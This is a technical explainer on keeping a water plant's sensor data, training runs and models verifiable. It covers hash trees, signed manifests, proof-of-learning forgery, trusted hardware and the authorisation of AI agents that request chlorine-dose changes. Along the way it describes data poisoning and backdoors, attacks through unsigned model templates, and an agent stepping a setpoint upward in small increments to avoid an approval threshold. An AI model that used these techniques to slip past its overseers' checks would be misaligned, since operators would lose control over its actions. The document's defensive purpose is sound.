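Suppose the dosing PLC reports 0.82 milligrams per litre over Modbus, and the gateway sends the value to the historian in SignAndEncrypt mode. The historian can verify that the gateway sent 0.82, but not that the value came from the PLC. A laptop on the Modbus side could have supplied the number, or an intruder could have changed it inside the gateway. Help Net Security notes that a gateway does not protect messages beyond its coverage. The gateway is still a real improvement if it reduces the unprotected part from a whole network to a short cable in a locked cabinet.

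Even when the connections on both sides of a gateway are secure, whoever controls the gateway can alter readings from every device behind it. The gateway verifies each sensor's MAC, removes it and computes a new one for the next connection. It may also convert units or replace timestamps, and then the sensor's original MAC would no longer match even if the gateway passed it on. A plant that wants to check readings back to the sensor has to protect the individual messages, not just the connections, and store each original message alongside the converted value. Where this is impossible, the historian should record the gateway as the authenticated source.

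Das and colleagues propose a method for when the device that collects the messages may itself be dishonest. They designed it for reports on a controller's software, but it could also protect readings:

1. Each sensor picks a secret number and hashes it repeatedly to form a chain of keys. Hashing any key gives the one before it, and nobody can compute the chain in the other direction. The sensor sends the collector only the first key, and the collector signs it.
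2. The sensor adds two MACs to each reading. The collector can check one immediately. The other uses the next key in the chain, which only the sensor knows.
3. The collector signs a batch of readings.
4. The sensor then releases the keys for that batch. Anyone can hash them back to the first key and check the second MACs.

The collector cannot forge the second MAC before it signs the batch, because it does not yet have the key. Its own signature prevents it from changing the readings later. It could still sign a second, conflicting batch, but comparing the two would expose this. The method added about 0.006 milliseconds of computation per report on a Raspberry Pi, far less than a signature.

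### One-way transfer out of the plant

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source on one side and a light detector on the other, connected by a single optical fibre. GovWin's *Cybersecurity for Operational Technology Networks* describes a common arrangement in which a historian is placed in a buffer zone between the plant and office networks, with one-way transfer. Engineers can then train models on the historian's copy of the data.

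The receiver cannot ask for a lost message again, so the sender has to number its messages and send them more than once. If the link loses one reading in 10,000, the water plant loses about 104 a day. Sending every reading twice reduces the loss to about one every three months, provided the two copies are lost independently. Interruptions often affect many messages in a row, so the sender should wait some time before sending the second copy.

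Secured OPC UA and TLS connections cannot cross a diode, because both sides have to answer each other during set-up. The secured connection therefore ends at the sending side, as it does at a gateway. A digital signature needs no reply, so a batch signed by the PLC can still be verified on the other side, provided every reading in it arrives. At the same loss rate and without repetition, about 7% of the one-minute batches would fail verification.

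A diode does not stop false readings from leaving the plant. It also blocks data the plant needs from outside, including new lists of revoked certificates and, at the water plant, each month's retrained model. Staff have to bring these in by another route and check their signatures before loading them.

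## Keeping stored data sets and training runs verifiable

A reading may sit in the historian for weeks before a model trains on it, and in that time staff clean it, label it and copy it to other machines. For this period, the May 2025 sheet from NSA and its partners recommends that the plant hash its data and sign the original version, and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends recording where the data came from and what happened to them in an append-only database, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

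The sheet also recommends that staff verify the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. But the certificate remains valid if an intruder edits rows inside the genuine database, so the training program should also recompute the hashes of the data and compare them with the signed ones.

The provenance record is meant to keep any single party from manipulating the data undetected. A plant that holds both the record and all the signing keys could still rewrite everything. If it sends one 32-byte hash a day to an outsider, such as the model's supplier or a regulator, it can no longer replace the readings unnoticed. The hash reveals nothing useful about the readings themselves.

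### One month of data, step by step

The table applies these measures to the water plant's monthly retraining.

| Step | What the plant hashes | Who signs | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Raw readings in one-minute batches, combined into one hash a day | The PLC signs the batches, the historian the daily hash | Whether the data are those that arrived, with none missing |
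| Cleaning | The cleaned file, the cleaning program and its settings | The engineer who ran the program | Whether the program turns the raw file into the cleaned one |
| Labelling | The labels, in a separate file | Each person who assigned labels | Who marked a pump as healthy |
| Splitting | The lists of rows for training and testing, and the rule that produced them | The engineer who made the split | Whether the rule gives the same lists |
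| Training | The program, its settings, the starting parameters and the random seed | The training server | Which data the server claims to have used |
| Release | The model and every other file it needs to run | The engineer who approved the release | Whether the plant runs the approved files |

Data from outside, such as the contractor's records from "a comparable site", need a signature on arrival too. NSA suggests that buyers also require suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their products are free from known compromised data. The buyer can then hold the supplier responsible, but the certification doesn't rule out compromised data that the supplier hasn't noticed.

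Cleaning a data file changes its hash, so the cleaned file can't match the raw file's hash. The NSA advises storing each changed item as a new entry with a note of the change, which leaves the original in place. If a program did all the cleaning, an auditor can run it again on the raw file and compare the hash of the result with that of the cleaned file. If an engineer deleted rows by hand, the auditor can find the missing rows but has only the engineer's note to explain them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a manifest that ties a data set's hash to its sources, the hash of the preprocessing code and the rules for which data are eligible. The file format also matters, because "0.82" and "0.820" are the same measurement but produce different hashes.

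If the labels are stored in a separate file from the readings, correcting a maintenance label doesn't invalidate the signature on the readings. A contractor who labels failing pumps as healthy can still produce a valid signature, but that signature links the false labels to the contractor's key.

The split between training and test data is easy to overlook. C2PA, an industry group that publishes a standard for signed records of a file's origin, warns in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the split, or even with the order in which the training program reads the data. For instance, someone could move every hour with low chlorine into the test set, so that the model never trains on one. If a random seed determines the split, an engineer could try hundreds of seeds and keep one that gives a convenient split. The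 plant can prevent this by fixing the seed before the month begins.

### A hash tree for one day of readings

Anyone who wants to check a single hash of the day's file needs all 16.6 megabytes, and a mismatch does not show where the change is. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids both problems. The plant builds one each night:

1. It hashes each of the day's 1,440 one-minute batches. A batch holds 720 readings, or 11,520 bytes, and its hash takes 32 bytes.
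2. It adds fixed filler values to bring the number of hashes to 2,048, the next power of two.
3. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,024. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Since 2,048 = 2<sup>11</sup>, this takes 11 rounds, and the tree has a depth of 11.
4. It signs the root together with the date and the number of batches. Without the date, someone could pass off another day's signed readings as this day's.

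The model's supplier may want to check the batch from 14:03 without receiving the rest of the day's data. The plant sends the batch and 11 hashes. The first hash covers the neighbouring batch from 14:02, the second covers 14:00 and 14:01, the third covers 14:04 to 14:07, and each later hash covers twice as many places in the tree as the one before. The supplier hashes the batch, combines the result with the first hash and hashes again, then repeats this step with the other ten. If the final value equals the signed root, the batch belongs to the signed day. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 352 bytes.

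Suppose an intruder changes the 14:03:07 reading from 0.82 to 0.72. The hash of that batch changes, and so does every hash above it, 12 in all, including the root. The intruder can recompute the whole tree but can't sign the new root without the key. If the plant kept the original tree, which takes about 92 kilobytes without the filler, an engineer can compare the two versions from the root downwards. Only one branch differs at each level, so the engineer reaches the 14:03 batch in 11 steps. The tree does not show which of the 720 readings changed or what its original value was, so the plant still needs a backup.

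The tree also reveals deletions. If the PLC signs each batch separately and someone removes the forty minutes in March when the chlorine fell too low, every remaining signature is still valid. The root would no longer match. (Numbering the batches would expose the gap too, if someone checks the numbers.)

The plant can combine the 30 daily roots in a second tree of depth 5. A proof that one batch belongs to the month's data then takes 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and a single monthly root identifies the whole raw data set.

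### Binding a model to its data

The simplest link between a model and its data is a signed manifest, a short file that lists the root of the training data and the hashes of the model, labels, code and settings. Software developers already have formats for such records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, which treats a supply chain as a series of steps with a signed record of each. An in-toto statement identifies one or more files by their hashes and gives the type and content of a claim about them. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, uses this format to record how a developer built a program. A plant could use the same format to record that a model file came from training on a particular data set.

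The next step is to sign the model. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore, a popular signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the service records the signature in a public log. An isolated plant network can't reach the login service or the log. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format suits plants better because it also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes. The water plant could sign models with certificates from its own certificate authority.

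| Format | What it records | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto and SLSA | The steps that produced a file, with a signature for each | In use for software; SLSA does not cover a file's path from builder to user |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Hashes of the files in a model's directory | NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue; checks at download were still manual in July 2026 |
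| CycloneDX bill of materials | The components of a product, including models and data sets | Published as the standard ECMA-424 |
| C2PA Content Credentials | A file, its sources and its signer | Guidance covers data sets, splits, models and fine-tuning, but not yet combinations of several models |
| Lifecycle attestation at the IETF, an internet standards body | The chain from training data to a model's output | A draft |

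The manual signature checks reported in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) are a serious weakness, because a signature offers no protection until someone verifies it. The model server at the water plant should automatically reject unsigned models, so that the check does not depend on an engineer remembering to do it.

A bill of materials lets a plant find every product that contains a faulty component. An AI bill of materials can name the model in a product, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that it does not record the process that produced a change.

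C2PA's format fits monthly retraining well, although C2PA designed it for photographs and video. Data files usually can't hold a signed record inside them, so the record goes into a separate file beside them. Each model's record lists the model's "ingredients" with their hashes. The record for November's model would list October's model and November's data. If the plant discovers in December that someone falsified data in June, it can follow these records forward and find every model that descends from that data. One of the guidance's examples specifies the outdated hash function SHA-1 for a model file, and plants should not copy that choice.

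The signature also has to cover the files released alongside a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a language model's accompanying templates and settings, which developers often leave unsigned. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it.

A plant has the same problem with scaling files. Suppose the dosing model expects chlorine as a fraction of the probe's range, so the software divides each reading by 5, a value stored in a settings file. If an intruder changes the 5 to a 10, the signature on the model's parameters is still valid, but a reading of 0.82 reaches the model as 0.082 instead of 0.164. The model then requests more chlorine because its input corresponds to half the true concentration.

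Engineers often quantise a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device. The quantised file has a different hash, so the original model's signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examines this problem in language models. A plant that quantises a model to run inside a PLC should keep a signed record of the conversion as a separate step and also sign the quantised file.

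### Checking the training itself

All these records depend on the honesty of whoever signs them. If the operator of the training server trains on an altered copy of the data but lists the root of the clean set, every hash and signature in the manifest will still be valid. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own audit trail for learning systems, where intact hashes and an exact replay of the recorded events show that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

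*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying the data, the training process and the finished model separately. In its example of a malware detector, a check found no poisoned samples in the training data. But the training process lacked two protective techniques, and the finished detector missed every disguised sample in the test.

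The most direct way to check a training claim is to repeat the training and compare the models. For a small industrial model this may take minutes or hours, and it is probably the best choice for the water plant. However, an honest repeat can give a slightly different model, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, since each sum rounds down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and different GPU models split them differently, so honest runs on different GPUs can produce trained models with different hashes.

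In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the rounding, the random numbers and the order of the data, so that ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs produce identical bits. Anyone can replay a single training step and compare the result with a published hash. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised software. A plant can avoid most of this slowdown by keeping an identical computer for audits and using the deterministic mode that common training software offers.

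#### Proof-of-learning and its successors

When repeating the whole training run takes too much computation, an auditor can repeat only parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this approach for people who want to show that they trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at regular intervals, and records which data the model was trained on between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next steps and accepts the record if the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow some difference because of rounding.

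A forger can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1, and the forger has a stolen finished model at a distance of 5 from a plausible starting point. The forger invents checkpoints 0.05 apart on a straight line between the two and supplies data on which training barely changes the model. Each replay ends almost where it began, within 0.1 of the next false checkpoint, so the verifier accepts it.

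In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that checking at shorter intervals stops this attack. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. Some exploited the fact that the verifier checks only the largest changes, which let a forger influence which steps the verifier would repeat. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training behaves.

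In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) examined how to verify which data a trainer had used. They noticed that a model predicts data unusually well just after training on them, and that this effect then fades. A verifier can look for the effect at each checkpoint using a small sample of the data. The trainer also has to commit to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a matching training history later. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But the method will almost certainly miss a false claim about only a few data points, which matters because a few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

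Random checks have the same weakness. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, published a system in November in which the trainer seals a record of every step before the auditor chooses which ones to repeat. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the probability of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the auditor finds ten false steps with a probability of 41%, five with 23% and a single one with only 5%. To catch a single false step with 90% probability, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

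Xia and colleagues improve the odds of catching cheating by checking more of the steps that look unusual in the trainer's own records. For two kinds of altered learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with purely random checks. When the trainer had skipped steps in ways that did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer. These results depend on the auditor knowing roughly what kind of cheating to expect, because the researchers set the number of checks using known attacks. The system is not designed to detect poison in data that the client supplied and approved.

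Two other recent methods avoid repeating most steps. *OVIG* (2026) compares the direction and size of the changes during training and allows for differences that arise from using different computers. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick tests of the model's behaviour with occasional replays. They tested this on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their method can also determine whether a trainer left out particular data, which a plant would want to know after discovering that a sensor had been sending false values.

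### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. Suppose the water plant trains its model inside such an environment. The program hashes the data it reads, trains the model and signs a manifest containing the hashes of the data and the trained model. The supplier can check the attestation and then trust the manifest without repeating the training, as long as it trusts the processor's manufacturer and has inspected the program.

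Older trusted execution environments protect only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full-scale training inside them often impractical. Its design keeps the model and the checking program in the protected area, sends the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU and recomputes random parts of the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that newer hardware extends the protection to the GPU and its connections. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest a processor and GPU together. A small dosing model might not need a GPU.

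The main weakness is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a small device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, and the paper describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic. This matters a great deal in a dispute between a plant and its supplier, because the plant owns the building and could open the server. The attestation would be more convincing if a third party ran the server.

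### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the trainer first commits to the data and the model, which fixes both without revealing them. The trainer then proves that the stated procedure produces that model from that data. The proof needs no trusted hardware, and a single false step would make it fail. This makes such proofs much stronger than random checks, but most are still very slow.

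Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of earlier systems. The table adds their own system and one for decision trees.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Neural network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | Training |
| ZKAudit | Neural network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step | Training |
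| Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | Training with a privacy guarantee |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees, 30,001 rows of data | 22 minutes | Training |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | One test of the finished model |

At Kaizen's speed, a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days to prove. The proof in the last row is fast because it leaves out the training. The trainer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The trainer then proves how well the model did on that data. Liang and colleagues estimated the times by adding up measurements of separate parts, so a complete system may be slower.

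*ZKPROV* (2025) reports a method that proves in under a second that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on an authorised data set. A proof that fast can hardly cover every training step, so plant operators should check exactly which link between model and data it does cover.

Decision trees are the most promising case for industry. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) produced proofs of training for XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees and work well on tables of data. A model that predicts whether a pump will fail within 30 days could be of this kind. They used whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences, and this changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The largest data set they used for proofs had 40,000 rows and 54 columns, and its proof took 53 minutes on a fast network and 154 gigabytes of traffic.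 A month of minute-by-minute averages from 12 sensors at the water plant has a similar number of rows, 43,200, so a monthly proof is already practical for such a model.

The ZKBoost proof is interactive, so the verifier has to take part while the trainer produces it. ZKBoost leaves a version that anyone can check to future work. The supplier could convince the plant that it trained the model as agreed, but the plant could not use the proof to convince an investigator a year later. A MAC has the same limitation for non-repudiation.

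### Training across several plants

Five water companies might want to train one model together because none of them has recorded enough pump failures to train one alone. If they don't want to share their data, they can use federated learning, in which a coordinator sends the current model to each company. Each company trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

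Each plant should sign its update together with the round number and the hash of the model it started from. Otherwise an outsider could submit an update in a plant's name or resend one from an earlier round. The coordinator can put each round's updates in a hash tree and sign the root, which lets each plant verify that the coordinator received its update unchanged. The plants would need to see all the updates to check the average too.

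ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) lists federated learning among the technologies for preserving integrity. It reduces the number of places where someone could alter the shared data, but it also prevents anyone from inspecting that data. Suppose four plants each send an update that raises a parameter by 0.02, and a fifth, which an attacker controls, sends −0.48. The average is −0.08, so one correctly signed update has reversed the change sent by the other four. If the coordinator uses the median instead, the result is 0.02.

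But the median requires the coordinator to see each update, which can reveal something about the data behind it. NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, which lets participants compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In its simplest form, the coordinator learns only the sum of −0.40 and can't tell which plant caused it. The plants could agree on a limit of, say, 0.05 for each change and prove in zero knowledge that they respect it. The fifth plant could then lower the average by only 0.01, to 0.006, though it could do so again in every round.

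In *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, Juels and Koushanfar (2024) propose protected pipelines that prove where training data came from without disclosing the data. They point out that data received over TLS, like readings in OPC UA's Sign mode, carry no signature that an outsider could check. One solution is for the source to sign the data, as a PLC can. Another, which requires no change to the source, is to fetch the data with secure hardware or a special cryptographic protocol.

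For the five companies, a training program in secure hardware could verify the PLCs' signatures, train on the data and sign the update. The coordinator would learn that an approved program had used readings from registered PLCs, without seeing the readings themselves. This would stop a plant from inventing its data, though a reprogrammed sensor could still supply false readings.

### Deleting data from an append-only record

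Append-only records conflict with any duty to delete. NSA recommends an append-only database "where feasible" but concedes that plants may need to delete older material, and it does not explain how to do both. The water plant rarely needs to delete data to save space, but it may have to delete personal data. Maintenance labels may name the technician who wrote them, and EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased.

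The usual solution is to store only hashes and signatures in the permanent record and keep the data elsewhere. The plant can then delete a batch and add a signed entry that gives the reason. In a hash tree, the hash of the deleted batch stays in place, so the plant can still check every other batch of that day against the root.

A bare hash may reveal what the plant deleted. If a record contains only the name of one of 40 technicians, anyone with the staff list can hash all 40 names and find the match. The plant should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, as Xia and colleagues do in their audit system, and delete that number along with the record. It could instead encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key when deleting the record.

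Deletion also makes audits harder. Once part of a training set is deleted, nobody can repeat the training exactly, and the deleted data may still influence the model. The plant can avoid most of this by replacing names with numbers before it hashes the labels and keeping the list matching numbers to names outside the record. It can then erase a technician's entry on the list without changing the training set. Other details, such as shift times, could still identify the person, so the plant may have to remove those too.

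Someone could also use an approved deletion process to hide forty minutes of measurements from March. The plant should require a second person to sign each deletion, and should keep measurements as long as any model trained on them is in use, unless the law requires their deletion.

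## Authenticating the people and software that change data or request actions

A rule that two people must sign each deletion fails if one engineer knows both passwords. Signatures on data, models and requests help only if the plant controls who can use the signing keys. The plant also has to decide what each person and program may do after logging in.

Seven kinds of user, some of them programs, can change the water plant's data or its process. The table shows one sensible way to assign them credentials and permissions.

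| User | What the user must prove | Credential | What the user may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Being a particular person on the current shift | Badge and PIN | Change setpoints and acknowledge alarms, but not edit stored readings |
| Maintenance contractor | Being a particular person with an open work order | Personal account with a second factor, valid for the job | Work on the listed pumps and write maintenance reports |
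| Data engineer | Being a particular member of the data team | Personal account with a hardware security key | Export and clean copies of the readings, but not change the originals |
| Labeller | Being the person assigned to a data set | Personal account and signing key | Add labels, but not edit readings |
| Training pipeline | Being the approved program on the training server | Short-lived certificate | Read signed data and produce models, but not install them |
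| Deployed model | Being the approved release on the model server | Certificate whose private key stays on the server | Read live values and request doses from 1.0 to 3.0 milligrams per litre |
| AI agent | Being the approved agent, with a task from someone entitled to give it | Its own certificate and an expiring token | Request the one change that the token covers |

The contractor who repaired a pump may also label its data, because they know best why it failed. But the contractor has a reason to record a poor repair as a success. A data engineer could check a sample of the labels against the spare parts the plant paid for.

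### Roles and separated duties

With role-based permissions, the plant grants permissions to a role such as "operator" and then assigns people to it. Granting 15 permissions individually to each of 20 operators would take 300 entries, while a shared role takes 35 (15 permissions and 20 memberships). When an operator leaves, an administrator removes only one membership.

People tend to accumulate access roles over time. An operator who moves to the data team and keeps the old role can both change the chlorine dose and edit the records of what happened. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about the identity of AI agents, describes broad roles as a persistent problem even in organisations with modern access systems.

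Roles are also coarse. A rule such as "operators may change setpoints" doesn't specify by how much, when or under what conditions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists the Next Generation Access Control standard, which bases decisions on attributes of users and objects. With such rules, the plant could accept a dose change only from someone on the current shift, and only while the outlet probe is working.

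Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. At the water plant, whoever changes the training data must not approve the release of the model trained on that data. Otherwise an engineer could delete the forty minutes of low chlorine readings from March, retrain the model and approve its release, with a valid signature at every step.

The simplest way to enforce this is to forbid anyone to hold both roles, but that requires enough staff to fill them separately. A plant with two data engineers could give both roles to each engineer and apply the rule to each data set instead. One cleans November's data, the other approves November's model, and they swap in December. The release program checks who signed the data, labels and cleaning notes, and blocks the release if the person approving the model is one of them.

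This comparison has to be between people rather than accounts, because an engineer with both an ordinary and an administrator account would otherwise pass as two people. So would an engineer and an AI agent acting for them. An administrator who assigns roles can also get around the rule, so changes to roles need a second person too.

Dual approval requires two people to agree to the same action, such as a large change of dose. Suppose each approver misses one bad request in five. If they judge independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad requests. If the second trusts the first, 20% get through. The second approver should therefore look at the measurements before seeing the first one's decision. Two AI agents built on the same model would make a poor pair of approvers, because one misleading document could lead both to approve a bad request.

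### Shared screens, emergencies and remote vendors

The plant can keep its shared control-room account for viewing and require a tap of a personal badge only when someone changes a setpoint. The tap takes about a second, and the record then shows which screen was used and who made the change. The badge reader should require a new tap for each change, because otherwise someone will leave a badge in place.

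Under the draft amendment to the IEC standard, a component may rely on a system-wide login service instead of keeping its own list of users. This suits small controllers and lets the plant revoke a departing employee's access everywhere at once. But a network failure could lock out every operator, possibly during the incident they need to deal with, so the panel next to the pumps needs a login that works without the network.

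The standard's term for emergency access is "firecall". At the water plant, a physical button beside the pump could put the dosing into a predetermined safe state without any login. Stopping the chlorine alone would send undisinfected water to customers, so engineers might define the safe state to include closing the outlet valve. For anything beyond the safe state, shift operators could open a sealed envelope containing a one-time password, which would set off an alarm and lead to a review the next day. AI agents should not have access to either route. Data engineers need to know when someone uses one, because data from the following hours will reflect unusual manual control and may not belong in the training set.

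Vendors often maintain pumps, controllers and models over the internet. The IEC draft has separate requirements for access through untrusted networks and for ending remote sessions. A plant can keep the connection closed until an operator opens it for a named technician and a stated job. It can also route the session through an intermediate computer that records the activity, and end the session after two hours. A single account for the whole vendor would be worse than a shared control-room login, because the plant has no roster showing which of the vendor's technicians were at work. If the vendor checks its technicians' identities itself, the plant also depends on the vendor to remove access for people who leave. The supplier of the dosing model may not need a remote login if it receives exported data and delivers signed models.

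A vendor might also send an AI agent instead of a technician. This case is harder, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project on the subject.

### One request from an AI agent, step by step

Suppose the water company adds an AI agent that reads weather forecasts, laboratory results and delivery notes, and requests changes to the chlorine dose. The agent runs on the business network, and its requests reach the dosing PLC through a gateway. At 10:20, after heavy rain has clouded the river water, the agent calculates that the dose should rise from 2.0 to 2.4 milligrams per litre. The design below combines existing standards, though few plants are likely to have all of it.

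1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks the program and issues it a certificate valid for one hour. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying programs, and its companion software SPIRE can do this, and SPIRE can renew the certificate automatically.
2. At the start of the shift, the supervisor logs in and delegates a task. An authorisation server records that the agent may request chlorine doses between 1.8 and 2.6 until 14:00, and that any change of more than 0.2 needs an operator's approval. Supervisors can delegate only permissions that they hold themselves.
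3. At 10:20, the agent asks the server for permission to set 2.4. Because the change is 0.4, the server shows an operator the old value, the new value and the live readings. The operator approves with a badge. If nobody answers within five minutes, the request lapses and the dose stays at 2.0.
4. The server issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the agent, the supervisor, the operator and the dosing PLC. It also contains the value 2.4, an expiry time of 10:30 and a hash of the agent's public key.
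5. The agent sends its request with the token and signs the request with its private key. The gateway checks both signatures, the expiry time, the destination and the value, and whether anyone has used the token before.
6. The gateway passes the new setpoint to the PLC over a secured connection. The PLC accepts dosing requests from nowhere else on the network, and its own program rejects any dose outside 1.0 to 3.0, whoever asks.

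A modern PLC might check the token itself. When no supervisor is on duty at night, the agent can act on behalf of a function, such as "night dosing", within narrower limits that a named manager has approved in advance.

Authentication needs to cover the model as well as the program that uses it if someone can replace the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry design guide, recommends a short-lived identity tied to the agent's signed code and model, with a new check at each critical operation. The plant can do this for a model on its own server. If the agent calls a language model that another company hosts, the plant cannot hash the model and has to trust the provider to report the version correctly.

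The operator's approval must cover the exact value, or the agent could get approval for 2.4 and then send 2.9. The approval screen should also show the value from the request itself, not from the agent's description of it.

Expiry times work only if the clock is accurate. If the gateway's clock runs 20 minutes slow, it will accept the token until 10:50. When the token expires, the agent loses its authority, but the new dose stays in force. The plant could put a time limit on the setpoint as well, so the dose returns to 2.0 after two hours unless an operator extends the change.

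If the authorisation server fails, the agent cannot make new requests, but the PLC keeps dosing and operators can still use the local panel.

#### How often to ask a person

An agent that sends a request every ten minutes makes 48 in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who must approve them all will soon stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. If only changes above 0.2 milligrams need approval, and one change in 20 is that large, the operator sees two or three requests a shift and has time to consider each.

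But if the threshold applies only to single changes, the agent could go from 2.0 to 2.2, then to 2.4 and 2.6, without asking for approval. The server should therefore add up all the changes since a person last approved one.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of actions in advance. The supervisor does much the same by setting limits for the shift.

### The same request through a borrowed account

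NIST warns that giving the agent an operator's username and password does particular harm in sectors that need non-repudiation. The practice is quicker, and NIST describes it as common.

| | Agent with its own identity | Agent with an operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the gateway can verify | Which agent sent the request, for whom, and who approved it | That someone used the operator's account |
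| What the agent can request at 10:20 | A dose of 2.4 | Anything the operator may do |
| When its access ends | 10:30 | When someone changes the password |
| How to stop the agent | Revoke its certificate | Block the account, which also locks out the operator |
| Who answers for a wrong dose | The record separates the agent from the people | The operator can blame the agent, and the company can blame the operator |

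Giving the agent a permanent key solves only part of the problem, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. The same is true of an ordinary "bearer" token, and NIST notes that people often leave both in settings files and logs. The token for the 2.4 dose is safer because a thief would also need the agent's private key. DPoP, an extension of the authorisation standard OAuth 2.0, ties tokens to keys in this way. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

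An agent can also use a person's account without anyone sharing a password. If a data engineer runs an agent on a laptop under the engineer's own login, every command counts as the engineer's. If the engineer is allowed to clean training data, so is the agent, and the cleaned file may carry the engineer's signature even though the engineer never looked at it. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach. The plant should also give the agent its own signing key and have the engineer sign separately after reviewing the changes.

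### What products offer and what is only proposed

The basic parts of this design exist, but the standards for combining them are incomplete. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. Minimal permissions are easier to set for a dosing agent than for an office assistant, because engineers can list the dosing agent's legitimate actions in advance.

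*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes NIST's demonstration project as planned. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts in late October. The concept paper's use cases are office work, security and software development, so a plant cannot count on the project to produce an industrial example.

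The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the common login standard OpenID Connect, has worked on the subject since 2025. Its main report is *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025). In a use case closer to an industrial plant, the report treats identity and access management as a safety system for agents that act on the physical world. In March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the infrastructure agents depend on for detailed access decisions "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

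*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found none that covers everything. The table combines its assessments with NIST's.

| Technology | What it adds | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | An identity for each program | Available, but without authorisation |
| OAuth 2.0 with DPoP | Delegated access through tokens tied to a key | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a detailed action, such as a dose of 2.4 | Available as an OAuth extension |
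| Model Context Protocol | A common way for agents to reach tools and data | In use, but leaves identity to other standards such as OAuth |
| Transaction Tokens | Limits that stay attached when one agent calls another | In development |
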